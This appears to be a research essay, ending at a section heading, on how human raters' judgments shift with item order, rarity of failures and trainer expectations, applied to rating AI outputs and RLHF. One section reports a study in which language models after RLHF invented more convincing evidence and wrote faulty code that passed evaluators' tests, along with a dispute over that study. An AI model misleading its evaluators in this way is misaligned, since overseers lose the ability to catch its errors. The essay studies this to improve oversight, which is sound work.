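Professional essay marking points towards assimilation. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 146,727 marks that 88 experienced judges gave to 67,500 English essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. The exam authority distributed the essays at random. The researchers counted how many of a judge's previous nine marks were high, meaning 16 or more out of 20, and adjusted for each student's results on the rest of the test.

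An essay that followed nine high marks got 1.8 points more than a comparable essay with no high marks in the previous nine. Runs that long were very rare. In a more typical comparison, an essay got about 0.6 points more, or 13% of the standard deviation of the marks, when four of the previous nine marks were high than when only one was.

The analysis doesn't include the quality of the previous essays, so these figures combine contrast, assimilation and drift. A judge in a generous spell would tend to give higher marks to both the previous essays and the current one, so the result is weak evidence that one mark pulls up the next. It is stronger evidence against a large contrast effect, because only an even larger drift or assimilation effect could have hidden it.

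The pattern also varied greatly among the 88 judges. A run of nine high marks was associated with an increase of 4.5 points for the most affected judge and almost none for the least affected. The pattern was weaker among experienced judges and stronger among those whose marks more often differed enough from a colleague's to require a third reading of the essay.

Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, controlled the order of the items. They showed people an artistic photograph that a pilot group had liked or disliked, then one the group had rated neutral. Each participant saw every neutral photograph twice, once after a liked photograph and once after a disliked one. Sixteen people rated the neutral photographs 0.14 standard deviations higher after liked ones. Another 16 people rated faces, and the difference was 0.23 standard deviations. When the researchers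 asked only whether people preferred the photograph or not, the shift was about 2 percentage points.

These effects are small given how different the first photographs were. In the first experiment, participants rated the liked photographs at least one standard deviation above the disliked ones.

Olympic diving seems to show the opposite. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, studied 3,872 scores from eight finals in 2012 and 2016. In each final, eight pairs of divers competed over five or six rounds, and 11 judges scored every dive. Kramer correlated each judge's score for a dive with their score for the previous dive. Within rounds, the correlation averaged −0.21 and ranged from −0.36 to 0.00 across the eight finals. Kramer interpreted the negative correlations as a contrast effect.

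However, fair judges would also produce negative correlations. When one pair scores above the round's average, the other seven must average below it, so the next score is likely to be lower. With eight pairs in random order, this gives a correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14, without any influence between dives, which leaves −0.07 to explain. The pairs also dived in the same order in every round, so each final provides little more than one random ordering. Eight orderings are too few to rule out luck for such a small remainder.

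The same data can appear to show assimilation. When Kramer pooled all the rounds of each final, the correlation was positive in all eight finals, and as high as 0.29. Later dives were harder and got lower scores, so neighbouring dives would have had similar scores even if the previous dive didn't influence the judges. Ratings of an improving chatbot would show the same pattern if judges saw its versions in order, because outputs from the same version would be similar in quality.

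### Twenty documents, then a common set

The most direct test of how a run of good items affects later ratings comes from search engine research, which relies on people to judge whether documents are relevant to a query. Scholer, Kelly, Wu, Lee and Webber (2013) had 82 people judge documents on three topics, using a four-point scale. For each topic, the first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, depending on the person's group, and the next 28 were the same for everyone.

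People who started with documents of low relevance gave higher marks to the documents that everyone judged than people who started with moderately or highly relevant ones. Scholer and colleagues call this threshold priming, because the early documents seem to set how relevant a document must be before people call it relevant.

This contrast effect only partly supports the idea that good outputs make judges harsher, because the group that differed from the others was the one that had seen poor documents, and it marked more generously. If a middling start is the baseline, a run of poor items raised later marks, but a run of good ones did little to lower them.

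The effect may also weaken as people see more documents. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, cite Scholer and colleagues as saying that people can readjust once they see documents of more varied relevance. They also describe a 2004 experiment in which Huang and Wang varied the number of documents from 5 to 75. The order of the documents affected judgments for the numbers in between, but not for 5 or 75. Huang and Wang suspected that people with 75 documents were too tired to judge carefully.

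An earlier experiment by Eisenberg and Barry (1988) suggests a different reason for low marks during a run of good items. People rating 15 document descriptions on a seven-point scale avoided very high and very low marks at the start, apparently to save them for later. Those who saw the best documents first therefore marked them too low. Earlier documents couldn't have raised their standards, because they hadn't seen any. Researchers can leave the first few ratings in each session out of the analysis to avoid mistaking this caution for harshness.

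Sakai and colleagues tested the effect of order on a larger scale. They collected eight judgments on each of 32,375 topic-document pairs, with about 200 documents per topic. For four of the judgments, the documents that search engines had ranked highest came first, and for the other four the order was random. Judges who saw the highly ranked documents first tended to favour them, which is the opposite of what Eisenberg and Barry found. This looks more like assimilation, since these documents appeared among others that were probably relevant.

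Judges agreed with each other about equally well under both orders, but the two orders could produce quite different rankings of the search engines. Good agreement between judges therefore doesn't show that their marks are free of sequence effects, because if all the judges see outputs in the same order, their marks may all shift in the same direction.

Language models can show threshold priming too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, gave four models batches of documents on ten topics to score from 0 to 3. In each batch, test documents with an official score of 2 followed documents with official scores of either 3 or 0. When four test documents followed four others, all four models scored the test documents lower after the 3s than after the 0s. When eight followed eight, three models still did, but Llama 2 70B scored them slightly higher after the 3s. These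 are old models, but the result shows that a judge can mark an item down after good ones without being tired or bored, and without remembering anything from before the batch.

### Does a failure lose more than a recovery gains?

The hypothesis that judges punish failures after a good run is stronger than the claim that there is a contrast effect. If a poor item loses half a point when it follows good ones, and a good item gains half a point when it follows poor ones, that is ordinary contrast, and the effect is the same size for failures and successes. For failures to weigh more, as loss aversion would predict, the poor item has to lose more than the good item gains.

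None of the studies above can show this. The equation for the faces has one coefficient for the previous face's quality, so it gives gains and losses equal weight. Kramer's correlations also combine rises and falls. Zhao and colleagues counted only high marks, so they didn't measure the effect of a run of poor essays. Chang and colleagues compared neutral photographs after liked and disliked ones, but never after other neutral ones, so they can't tell how much of the difference was a gain and how much a loss.

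In a fair test, judges also rate the poor and good items among middling ones, which gives each item a baseline mark. The researcher can then compare how far the poor item's mark falls after a run of good items with how far the good item's mark rises after a run of poor ones. Both baselines should be well away from the ends of the scale, so that a ceiling doesn't hide part of the rise.

The closest evidence comes from video. Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2011), in *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality*, studied ratings that viewers gave continuously as a video's quality changed. Viewers lowered their ratings sharply when quality dropped but were slow to raise them when it recovered.

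The response is asymmetric, and the sharp reaction to drops fits the hypothesis. But the slow recovery is the opposite of contrast, which would have raised the ratings of good footage after a bad stretch instead of lowering them. A viewer who has just seen a fault may be waiting to see whether it comes back, which makes more sense for one continuous video than for separate answers to unrelated prompts. If judges of a chatbot did react this way, a failure would lower both its own mark and the marks of good answers that came soon after it.

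### What decides the direction

A common explanation is that the effect depends on how similar the items seem. In Thomas Mussweiler's 2003 model, judges who see two neighbouring items as alike look for further similarities and give them closer marks (assimilation), while judges who see them as different look for further differences and give marks that are further apart (contrast). Damisch and colleagues (2006) found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics got higher scores after high-scoring competitors, with a partial correlation of 0.31. In follow-up experiments, they produced either assimilation or contrast by changing how similar two athletes seemed, for example by giving them the same or different nationalities.

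The model is hard to use for predicting how judges of chatbots or voices will behave, because it can be adjusted to fit opposite results. Kramer expected assimilation in synchronised diving, since the divers are so alike. After finding negative correlations, he suggested that judges of synchronisation look for differences.

Similarity may instead decide whether neighbours influence each other at all. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) found neither contrast nor assimilation when 50 people rated the beauty of 75 varied photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. Each person rated the full set three times, twice in the same order and once in a different one. If neighbouring photographs had affected the ratings, the ratings should have changed more when the order changed. The standard deviation of the changes was 0.87 with the same order and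 0.90 with a new one, which was not a significant difference.

They then had people judge how squashed a series of ellipses looked. These items were much more alike, and both effects appeared. The standard deviation of the changes in ratings was 0.92 when the order stayed the same and 1.03 when it was new, so order accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the new-order condition. Some of what looks like rating noise may be sequence effects. But beauty and squashedness are different kinds of judgment, so the similarity of the items may not fully explain why the two experiments differed.

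On this evidence, sequence effects should be weaker for a chatbot that answers a wide range of prompts than for synthetic voices that all read similar sentences.

Whether judges show assimilation or contrast may also depend on how they work. In the Chinese exam, judges first put each essay in one of five classes and then chose a mark within the class. They worked quickly for five days on essays that all described the same pictures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more common when skilled people mark in this semi-automatic way. Most earlier essay experiments found contrast, and they typically used untrained judges who marked only a few essays. In one, college students gave mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. But a study of marks in the United States medical licensing exam found contrast using methods similar to those of Zhao and colleagues,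 so routine professional marking doesn't always produce assimilation.

Huang and colleagues argue that the previous item causes contrast and the previous rating causes assimilation. They tested this by having 30 students alternate between rating faces and ringtones. A high rating for a ringtone raised the rating of the next face, and vice versa. The quality of the preceding item, which was always of the other kind, had no effect. Ratings of ringtones did contrast with the ringtone two places earlier, but the equivalent effect for faces was too weak to be significant. This fits the idea that people carry over the number they have just given, whatever it was for, but contrast only things of the same kind.

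They also had students say their ratings aloud, to find out whether people tend to press the same key again. Assimilation was somewhat weaker than with key presses, but the difference narrowly missed significance.

If Huang and colleagues are right, seeing good outputs without rating them should leave only the contrast effect. Judges who use a good chatbot all day and then rate one poor answer would be harsher than judges who had rated the good answers too. The last experiment by Chang and colleagues is weak evidence against this idea. Twenty-four people watched for a red dot on the first photograph instead of rating it, yet they rated the neutral photograph 0.15 standard deviations higher after a liked one, a result that was only just significant (p = 0.048).

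### Carry-over between training rounds

In these studies, a run of good outputs did not reliably lead to harsher marks. The effects cancelled out for faces, raters gave essays higher marks after high-scoring ones, and ratings of varied photographs did not affect each other. The best evidence for harsher marks comes from threshold priming, but it shows only that people were stricter after a good start than after a poor one.

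Pairwise comparisons give chatbot projects some further protection, because harsher judging tends to affect both answers alike.

The effect of one item on later marks also fades quickly. In the face experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.18 for the previous rating and 0.07 for the one before that, and found no contrast with the face two places back. With these coefficients, one extra point on a rating adds 0.18 points to the next rating, 0.10 to the second, and less than 0.01 to the fifth. Time probably weakens the effect too, since Attali (2011) found less assimilation between essay marks when the judge took longer between them. An effect that fades within a few items can't last the week or more between training rounds.

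But the effect of earlier items doesn't have to last between sessions if every session creates it again. In a late round, almost every output is good, so a rare failure nearly always follows a run of good outputs. If that run lowers the failure's mark, it will do so in every session, and the developer will see what looks like a permanent rise in standards. This could explain harsher votes on old chatbots as the field improves, because the old chatbots now appear among better ones. Giving judges a poor output at the very start of a session would help distinguish this effect from a lasting change in their standards. There would be no previous items to affect its mark, but a lasting change would still lower it.

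## Rare failures: when judges become stricter and when they miss more

As a system improves, its failures become rare, and rarity alone can change how people judge. In some experiments, people began to count borderline cases as failures once clear failures became scarce. In others, they missed more of the real failures. The hypothesis predicts only stricter marking, so it matters which result applies to people who rate AI outputs.

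### Strictness and discriminability

Signal detection theory measures a judge's discriminability separately from the decision criterion. In its simplest form, each output gives the judge some amount of evidence that it has failed. The evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for sound outputs, and a bell curve with the same standard deviation but a higher average for failures. The distance between the two averages is the judge's discriminability, written d′. The judge flags an output as a failure when the evidence exceeds a threshold, the decision criterion.

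Suppose that d′ is 2 and that 50 of 1,000 outputs are failures.

| Judge | Threshold | Failures caught (of 50) | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 47 | 293 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 42 | 151 |
| Lax | 1.5 | 35 | 63 |

The strict judge catches 12 more failures than the lax one and raises about 230 more false alarms, although all three judges have the same discriminability.

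To see this, a researcher needs both the share of failures that the judge flags (H) and the share of sound outputs that the judge flags (F). Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The strict judge has z(H) = 1.5 and z(F) = −0.5, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. The lax judge has z(H) = 0.5 and z(F) = −1.5, which gives the same d′ but a c of +0.5. A neutral judge, whose threshold lies halfway between the two averages, has a c of 0.

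When failures are rarer, a smaller share of a judge's flags are correct, even if the judge stays the same. When half of the 1,000 outputs are failures, the strict judge catches 467 of them and wrongly flags 154 sound outputs, so 75% of its flags are correct. When only 50 of the outputs are failures, 14% of its flags are correct.

A judge who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore become more lenient as failures become rarer. With 19 sound outputs for every failure, an output is more likely to be a failure than sound only if the evidence exceeds a threshold of 1 + ln(19)/2, or about 2.5. A judge using that threshold wrongly flags 6 sound outputs but misses 34 of the 50 failures. A judge who misses more failures therefore isn't necessarily careless, but this threshold is too high if a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm.

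### Purple dots that became blue

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people can instead broaden a category as examples of it become rarer. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50%. For the other, it fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th dot and the 350th. By the end, the second group was calling colours in the middle of the range blue, though it had earlier called them not blue. The first group's judgments did not change.

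Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect by warning people that blue dots would become less common, but it remained. They also asked others to judge each colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a chance to win $10 for being among the five most consistent. People offered the bonus still shifted, but less than people who had received no such request. A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue, so judges might also become more lenient after rating a version that fails often.

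The effect also appeared with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of a series of 800, people began to see more of the neutral-looking faces as threatening. In the last experiment, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for research on human volunteers. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it causes itching. This experiment is the most like rating a chatbot, because people read short texts and decided whether each was acceptable.

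These results support the idea that judges become stricter, but in a narrower form than the hypothesis describes. Judgments changed mainly in borderline cases, because people were already calling the clear ones blue, threatening or unethical. Yes-or-no answers also can't show whether someone who already rejects a bad output would now give it a lower mark. And since the average dot became more purple, a contrast effect may have contributed.

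### Failures that people have to search for

In visual search, people look for a target among other things, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original 2005 experiment, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that misses have risen from about 10% to 30–40% or more across a wide range of tasks. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

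A leading explanation is that searchers have two thresholds. One is how much evidence they need to call an item a target, as in the table above, and the other is how long they search before deciding that there is nothing to find. On this account, searchers need more evidence and give up sooner when targets are rare. The time limit hardly matters for a single coloured dot, but it could matter a great deal for a long answer with an error near the end, because even a strict judge will miss the error if they stop before reaching it.

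### How accuracy feedback changes the result

The dot and search experiments also differed in feedback. Levari and colleagues never told people whether their answers were right, while many search experiments give this feedback after every trial. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference could explain the opposite results.

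The first experiment used data from 51 of the 60 people recruited online. Each person judged whether dots were blue, seeing 600 dots with accuracy feedback and 600 without it. In both conditions, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Without feedback, people widened the category of blue to include more of the ambiguous dots, but with feedback, the same people narrowed it. A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave a similar result, except that the category didn't widen for those who had done the task with feedback first.

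Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of whatever information they have. The neutral judge in the table shows how this could work. With 500 failures among 1,000 outputs, this judge flags 500, misses 79 failures and makes 79 false alarms. With only 50 failures, the same judge flags 193, misses 8 and makes 151 false alarms. Without feedback, the judge notices only that there are fewer flags, and may worry about having become too lenient. With feedback, the judge learns that nearly all the mistakes are now false alarms, and starts flagging less.

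Discriminability stayed about the same in most conditions and fell only slightly in the others, for instance from 2.59 to 2.33 for one group judging shapes with feedback. But a shift in the threshold doesn't explain everything. With feedback, people sometimes failed to call even the most obviously blue dots blue, and they answered faster once blue dots were rare, so some of those misses probably came from haste.

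In later studies with medical images, the narrowing with feedback has held up better than the widening without it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge whether skin lesions were cancerous, with cancer in either 50% or 20% of the images. With feedback, people were clearly laxer at 20% than at 50%. Without it, they were slightly stricter at 20% (c was 0.31, compared with 0.34 at 50%), but that difference could easily be chance.

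Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe got a similar result when 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for cancerous blood cells. When the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became laxer if they received feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Neither group changed significantly without feedback. The researchers point out that widening has been most reliable for judgments with no clear standard, such as where blue ends and purple begins, whereas cell images have a somewhat clearer standard.

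They also cite experiments in which people who knew that targets were rare became laxer without any feedback. In their own study, the professionals were already lax when they began without feedback, perhaps because they were used to seeing few cancerous cells at work. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices became stricter and experts laxer when fractures were rare, with no change in discriminability. Experience may also explain this difference between the groups, though it was only just significant (p = 0.04).

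Wolfe's study also tested whether changes in strictness persist after the task that caused them. People who had received feedback on a set with few cancers were laxer on their next set of 80 images, and the length of the delay between sets, sometimes a day or more, made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one. If this holds for AI outputs, judges who never learn whether they were right would carry little extra strictness from one round of training to the next.

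### Searching without feedback

The July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, people searched for the same kind of target when it was present in 40–60% of trials and when it was present in only 1–30%.

| Effect | Estimate, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the criterion towards misses when targets are rare | 1.80 | 1.46 to 2.14 |
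| Difference in discriminability | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Extra shift towards misses when people get feedback after every trial | 0.97 | 0.08 to 1.86 |

The first estimate is very large, while the difference in discriminability is not statistically significant. The rarer the targets, the further people's criterion moved.

The feedback estimate fits Lyu and colleagues' account, but it doesn't imply that people become stricter without feedback. The average shift was 1.80 and feedback accounts for about 0.97 of it, so people who searched without feedback still tended to miss more when targets were rare. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous cells, in which withholding feedback removed the shift towards misses without producing a reliable shift the other way.

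The exact sizes are uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because weak results went unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are the more likely reason. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions had enough data to include. The interval for feedback nearly reaches zero, and studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

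### What this implies for people rating AI outputs

None of these experiments followed people rating a series of improving AI outputs, so applying their results to that job is an inference. The most relevant fact about the job is that raters seldom learn of their mistakes, such as approving an answer that contains a false claim.

Judges who get no feedback are more likely to become stricter when flaws are easy to see and the standard is vague. Preachiness, padding and a slightly cold tone are matters of degree, like the colours between purple and blue, so judges may start to flag milder cases once the blatant ones are gone. This could explain the harsher votes on unchanged chatbots in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, but so could a contrast with newer chatbots.

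Strictness of this kind could hide progress from a developer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs are failures in an early round, and that a neutral judge with a d′ of 2 flags 295 outputs. In a later round only 50 of 1,000 are failures, but the judge's threshold has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The judge now flags 340 outputs, 15% more than before, even though failures have fallen by three quarters. Levari and colleagues warn that organisations working to reduce a social problem may similarly fail to notice their own success.

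Judges have to search for a wrong figure in a long answer or a bug in a program, much as screeners search for a knife in a suitcase. The search experiments suggest that judges will miss more of these errors as they become rarer, and a lack of feedback probably won't reverse this. Judges who have heard that the new version is much better may look even less carefully. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. The paper attributes this to the generic checks people ran, so the rarity of the defects may have played no part.

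Both changes could affect how a judge rates a single answer. The judge might mark down its tone more harshly than before and also miss a factual error they would have caught earlier, when they read more suspiciously. Training on such ratings would keep improving the qualities judges notice without correcting the errors they miss.

Pairwise comparisons solve only part of the problem. If the judge picks whichever output shows less evidence of failure, the threshold no longer matters, and a judge with a d′ of 2 prefers a sound output to a failure 92% of the time. But this assumes the judge examines both outputs properly, and a judge who stops reading before finding the error has no reason to prefer the sound one.

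Asking several people to label the same item doesn't necessarily reduce misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more targets when targets were rarer. Combining their labels reduced most kinds of error, but not misses when only 10% of the images contained a target. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets at that rate, and a majority vote makes such errors more common. If seven people each independently miss a target 55% of the time, the majority misses it 61% of the time.

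### Failures that became more convincing

Judges can also miss more failures because the failures have become harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgments of small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

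| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after RLHF, so failures had not become rare. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

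Less effort doesn't seem to be the reason. Evaluators spent an average of 558 seconds on each program written after RLHF and 540 seconds on each earlier one, and they ran slightly more tests on the later programs. When they judged answers, they used the full three minutes for both sets. The same people judged outputs from both models without knowing which model had produced which, so a lasting change in their standards probably isn't the reason either.

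After RLHF, the model's invented evidence was more believable, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote, whereas before RLHF they typically failed the first test.

Researchers dispute how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the experiment. They found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text, and that the reward model was never given the stories. Training could therefore reward a persuasive argument but hardly a correct answer. When they reran one version with full stories, a newer model and several other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%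 during training.

In their published reply, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The criticism weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The original evaluators still accepted more wrong outputs from the later models, whatever made those outputs persuasive. A developer who saw only the rise in missed errors could easily conclude that the judges had become careless.

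Judges miss more failures when the failures become more convincing or when the judges become laxer, but only laxer judging also reduces the number of sound outputs wrongly flagged. Suppose failures become harder to recognise, so that d′ falls from 2 to 1, while the judge's threshold stays at 1. The judge now catches only 25 of 50 failures but still wrongly flags 151 of the 950 sound outputs.

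## One trainer over many rounds: feedback that depends on current behaviour

A person who trains a system from start to finish watches it improve and can compare each new output with what the system usually does. A trainer who judges this way should praise less and criticise more harshly as the system gets better, much as the hypothesis predicts, but should still see differences between outputs as clearly as before.

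### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online recruits to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

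After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 and 50, with marks for praise and treats at one end and for scolding and a mild electric shock at the other. Each trainer watched three walks. The researchers had programmed the dog in advance, so the feedback had no effect on it. The first two walks were bad, alright or good, depending on the trainer's group, but the third was alright for everyone. The table shows how trainers rated the first step of the third walk.

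| First two walks | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 | 20.7 |

Trainers who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the other trainers tended to punish it. Fatigue can't explain this, because the task lasted only three short walks and fatigue would reduce the amount of feedback, not reverse its sign.

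However, trainers did not become steadily harsher as the earlier behaviour got better. Those who had watched a good dog were, if anything, milder than those who had watched an alright one, though the difference was not significant. Only the group that had watched a bad dog differed clearly from the others. In the threshold priming experiment, too, the people who differed from the rest were those who had started with poor items, and they were more generous.

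Trainers of the alright dog punished it for doing what it had always done, so they can't have compared it only with its own past behaviour. They knew that a faster route existed, and their dog had already ignored their feedback on two walks. The good dog's trainers had seen only one step of its decline when they gave this rating, and some may have given it the benefit of the doubt.

### Judging against usual behaviour

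MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A = Q − V

Q is the total reward expected if the agent (here, the dog) takes a particular action now and then behaves as usual. V is the total expected if it behaves as usual from now on, which is the average of Q over its possible actions, weighted by how often it chooses each one. The advantage A is therefore how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Trainers can't see V directly, so they must estimate it by watching the agent.

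Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 10 and 4. If it picks each half the time, V is 7, so the better action earns +3 and the worse one −3. The table shows what happens as the agent learns.

| How often the agent picks the better action | V | Feedback on the better action | Feedback on the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 8.8 | +1.2 | −4.8 |
| 95% | 9.7 | +0.3 | −5.7 |

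By the last row, praise for the better action has fallen by nine tenths and criticism of the worse one has nearly doubled. The trainer still rates the two actions 6 points apart, so the trainer can distinguish them as well as before. A developer might blame both changes on a jaded trainer, but here they happen because V, the reference point for the ratings, has moved.

The average size of a rating, ignoring its sign, also drops, from 3 points to 0.57, because the agent rarely does anything the trainer objects to.

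But fading praise for a familiar action is different from a weaker response to a new gain. If the agent in the last row discovers an action worth 13, the trainer gives it +3.3, more than either old action earned in the table. To find out whether a trainer still notices improvements, a developer should look at feedback on new behaviour, because average praise would fall even if the trainer still noticed them.

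According to MacGlashan and colleagues, professional animal trainers learn to give this kind of feedback deliberately. They reduce rewards for a good action as the animal adopts it, and reward a middling action only until the animal can do better. A third action, worth 7, would earn about +3 while the agent nearly always takes the action worth 4, and about −3 once the agent nearly always takes the one worth 10. The virtual dog's trainers similarly withdrew their approval of its middling step.

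### Why such feedback can help learning

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this model. After each action, it changes the agent's adjustable settings, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a) / π(a)

Here f is the trainer's feedback, α is the step size, π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and ∇π(a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the agent unchanged.

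Dividing by π(a) corrects for the agent taking some actions more often than others. The average push on θ is therefore the sum of f × ∇π(a) over all the actions. With two actions, anything that makes one more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount, so only the difference between their ratings affects the average push. That difference is 6 whether the trainer gives 10 and 4, +3 and −3, or +0.3 and −5.7.

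The same is true of any reference level that applies equally to every action in a situation. If feedback matches Q minus such a level on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a related method also converges when trained with advantage feedback if earlier actions share the credit.

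A trainer with rising standards could thus mark every action 5 points lower without changing what the agent learns on average. But individual updates would be less reliable, because constant criticism pushes the agent away from whatever it has just done, good or bad.

An older method, TAMER, estimates a fixed score for each action from the trainer's ratings and picks the action with the highest score. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that this assumes feedback depends only on the action's quality, not on the agent's current behaviour.

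If trainers give advantage feedback, TAMER can unlearn good behaviour. Suppose the agent usually takes the worst of the three actions worth 4, 7 and 10. It tries the middle action once and earns +3, then tries the best and earns +6. It adopts the best action, but the trainer's rewards for it then fall towards zero, and TAMER lowers its estimate for that action with each weak reward. When the estimate drops below 3, the agent returns to the middle action, which it still estimates at +3.

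MacGlashan and colleagues produced a similar failure on a small wheeled robot. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. First they trained it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into a high score. Then they trained it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier total that it pulled the score for staying below the score for moving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

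The researchers designed this case to expose the fault. They also compared the two methods on five other robot tasks, such as following the ball. COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH.

Their simulations are a fairer test because they varied the kind of feedback. In a grid world like the dog's, COACH learned best from a simulated trainer who gave advantage feedback, and 29% of TAMER's 99 runs never improved in 100 attempts. When the trainer gave each action a fixed score, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. So neither method is safer in general, and the choice depends on how trainers behave.

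A chatbot developer who pools absolute ratings from every round makes the same assumption as TAMER.

### When noise hides the praise

Advantage feedback becomes harder to distinguish from noise as the agent improves. Suppose the trainer's ratings contain random noise with a constant standard deviation of 1 point. In the two-action example, the better action at first earns +3, and noise makes this rating negative only about 0.1% of the time. Once the agent picks the better action 95% of the time, the rating averages +0.3, and noise makes it negative 38% of the time. It would then take about 100 times as many ratings as at first to establish that the trainer approves of the action.

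The worse action still stands out at −5.7, but the agent now takes it only once in 20 attempts. So late in training, a few ratings of rare failures contain much of the useful information, and the many ratings of good behaviour are mostly noise. The trainer gives less praise even though the differences in quality are as large as before.

### Why a shared reference cancels in a comparison

Pairwise comparisons avoid much of this problem. Suppose a judge values each output at its quality minus a reference level r. The judge's preference for A over B is then

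(qA − r) − (qB − r) = qA − qB

The reference cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so the win rate is the same whether the judge has in mind a poor early chatbot or an excellent late one.

This works exactly only if value rises in a straight line with quality. If losses instead count 2.25 times as much as gains, the results depend on where the reference sits. With two outputs 1 point apart and a noise scale of 1, the better one wins 73% of comparisons when both are above the reference and 90% when both are below it. Judges whose reference had risen past both outputs would therefore look more decisive. This effect could shrink or reverse if the value curve also flattens far from the reference.

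The judge must also hold both outputs to the same standard. A judge who recognises the new version's style may expect more of it. If they set the standard half a point higher for the new version, a true gap of 1 point counts as only 0.5, and its win rate falls from 73% to 62%.

### Do trainers taper off because they are tired?

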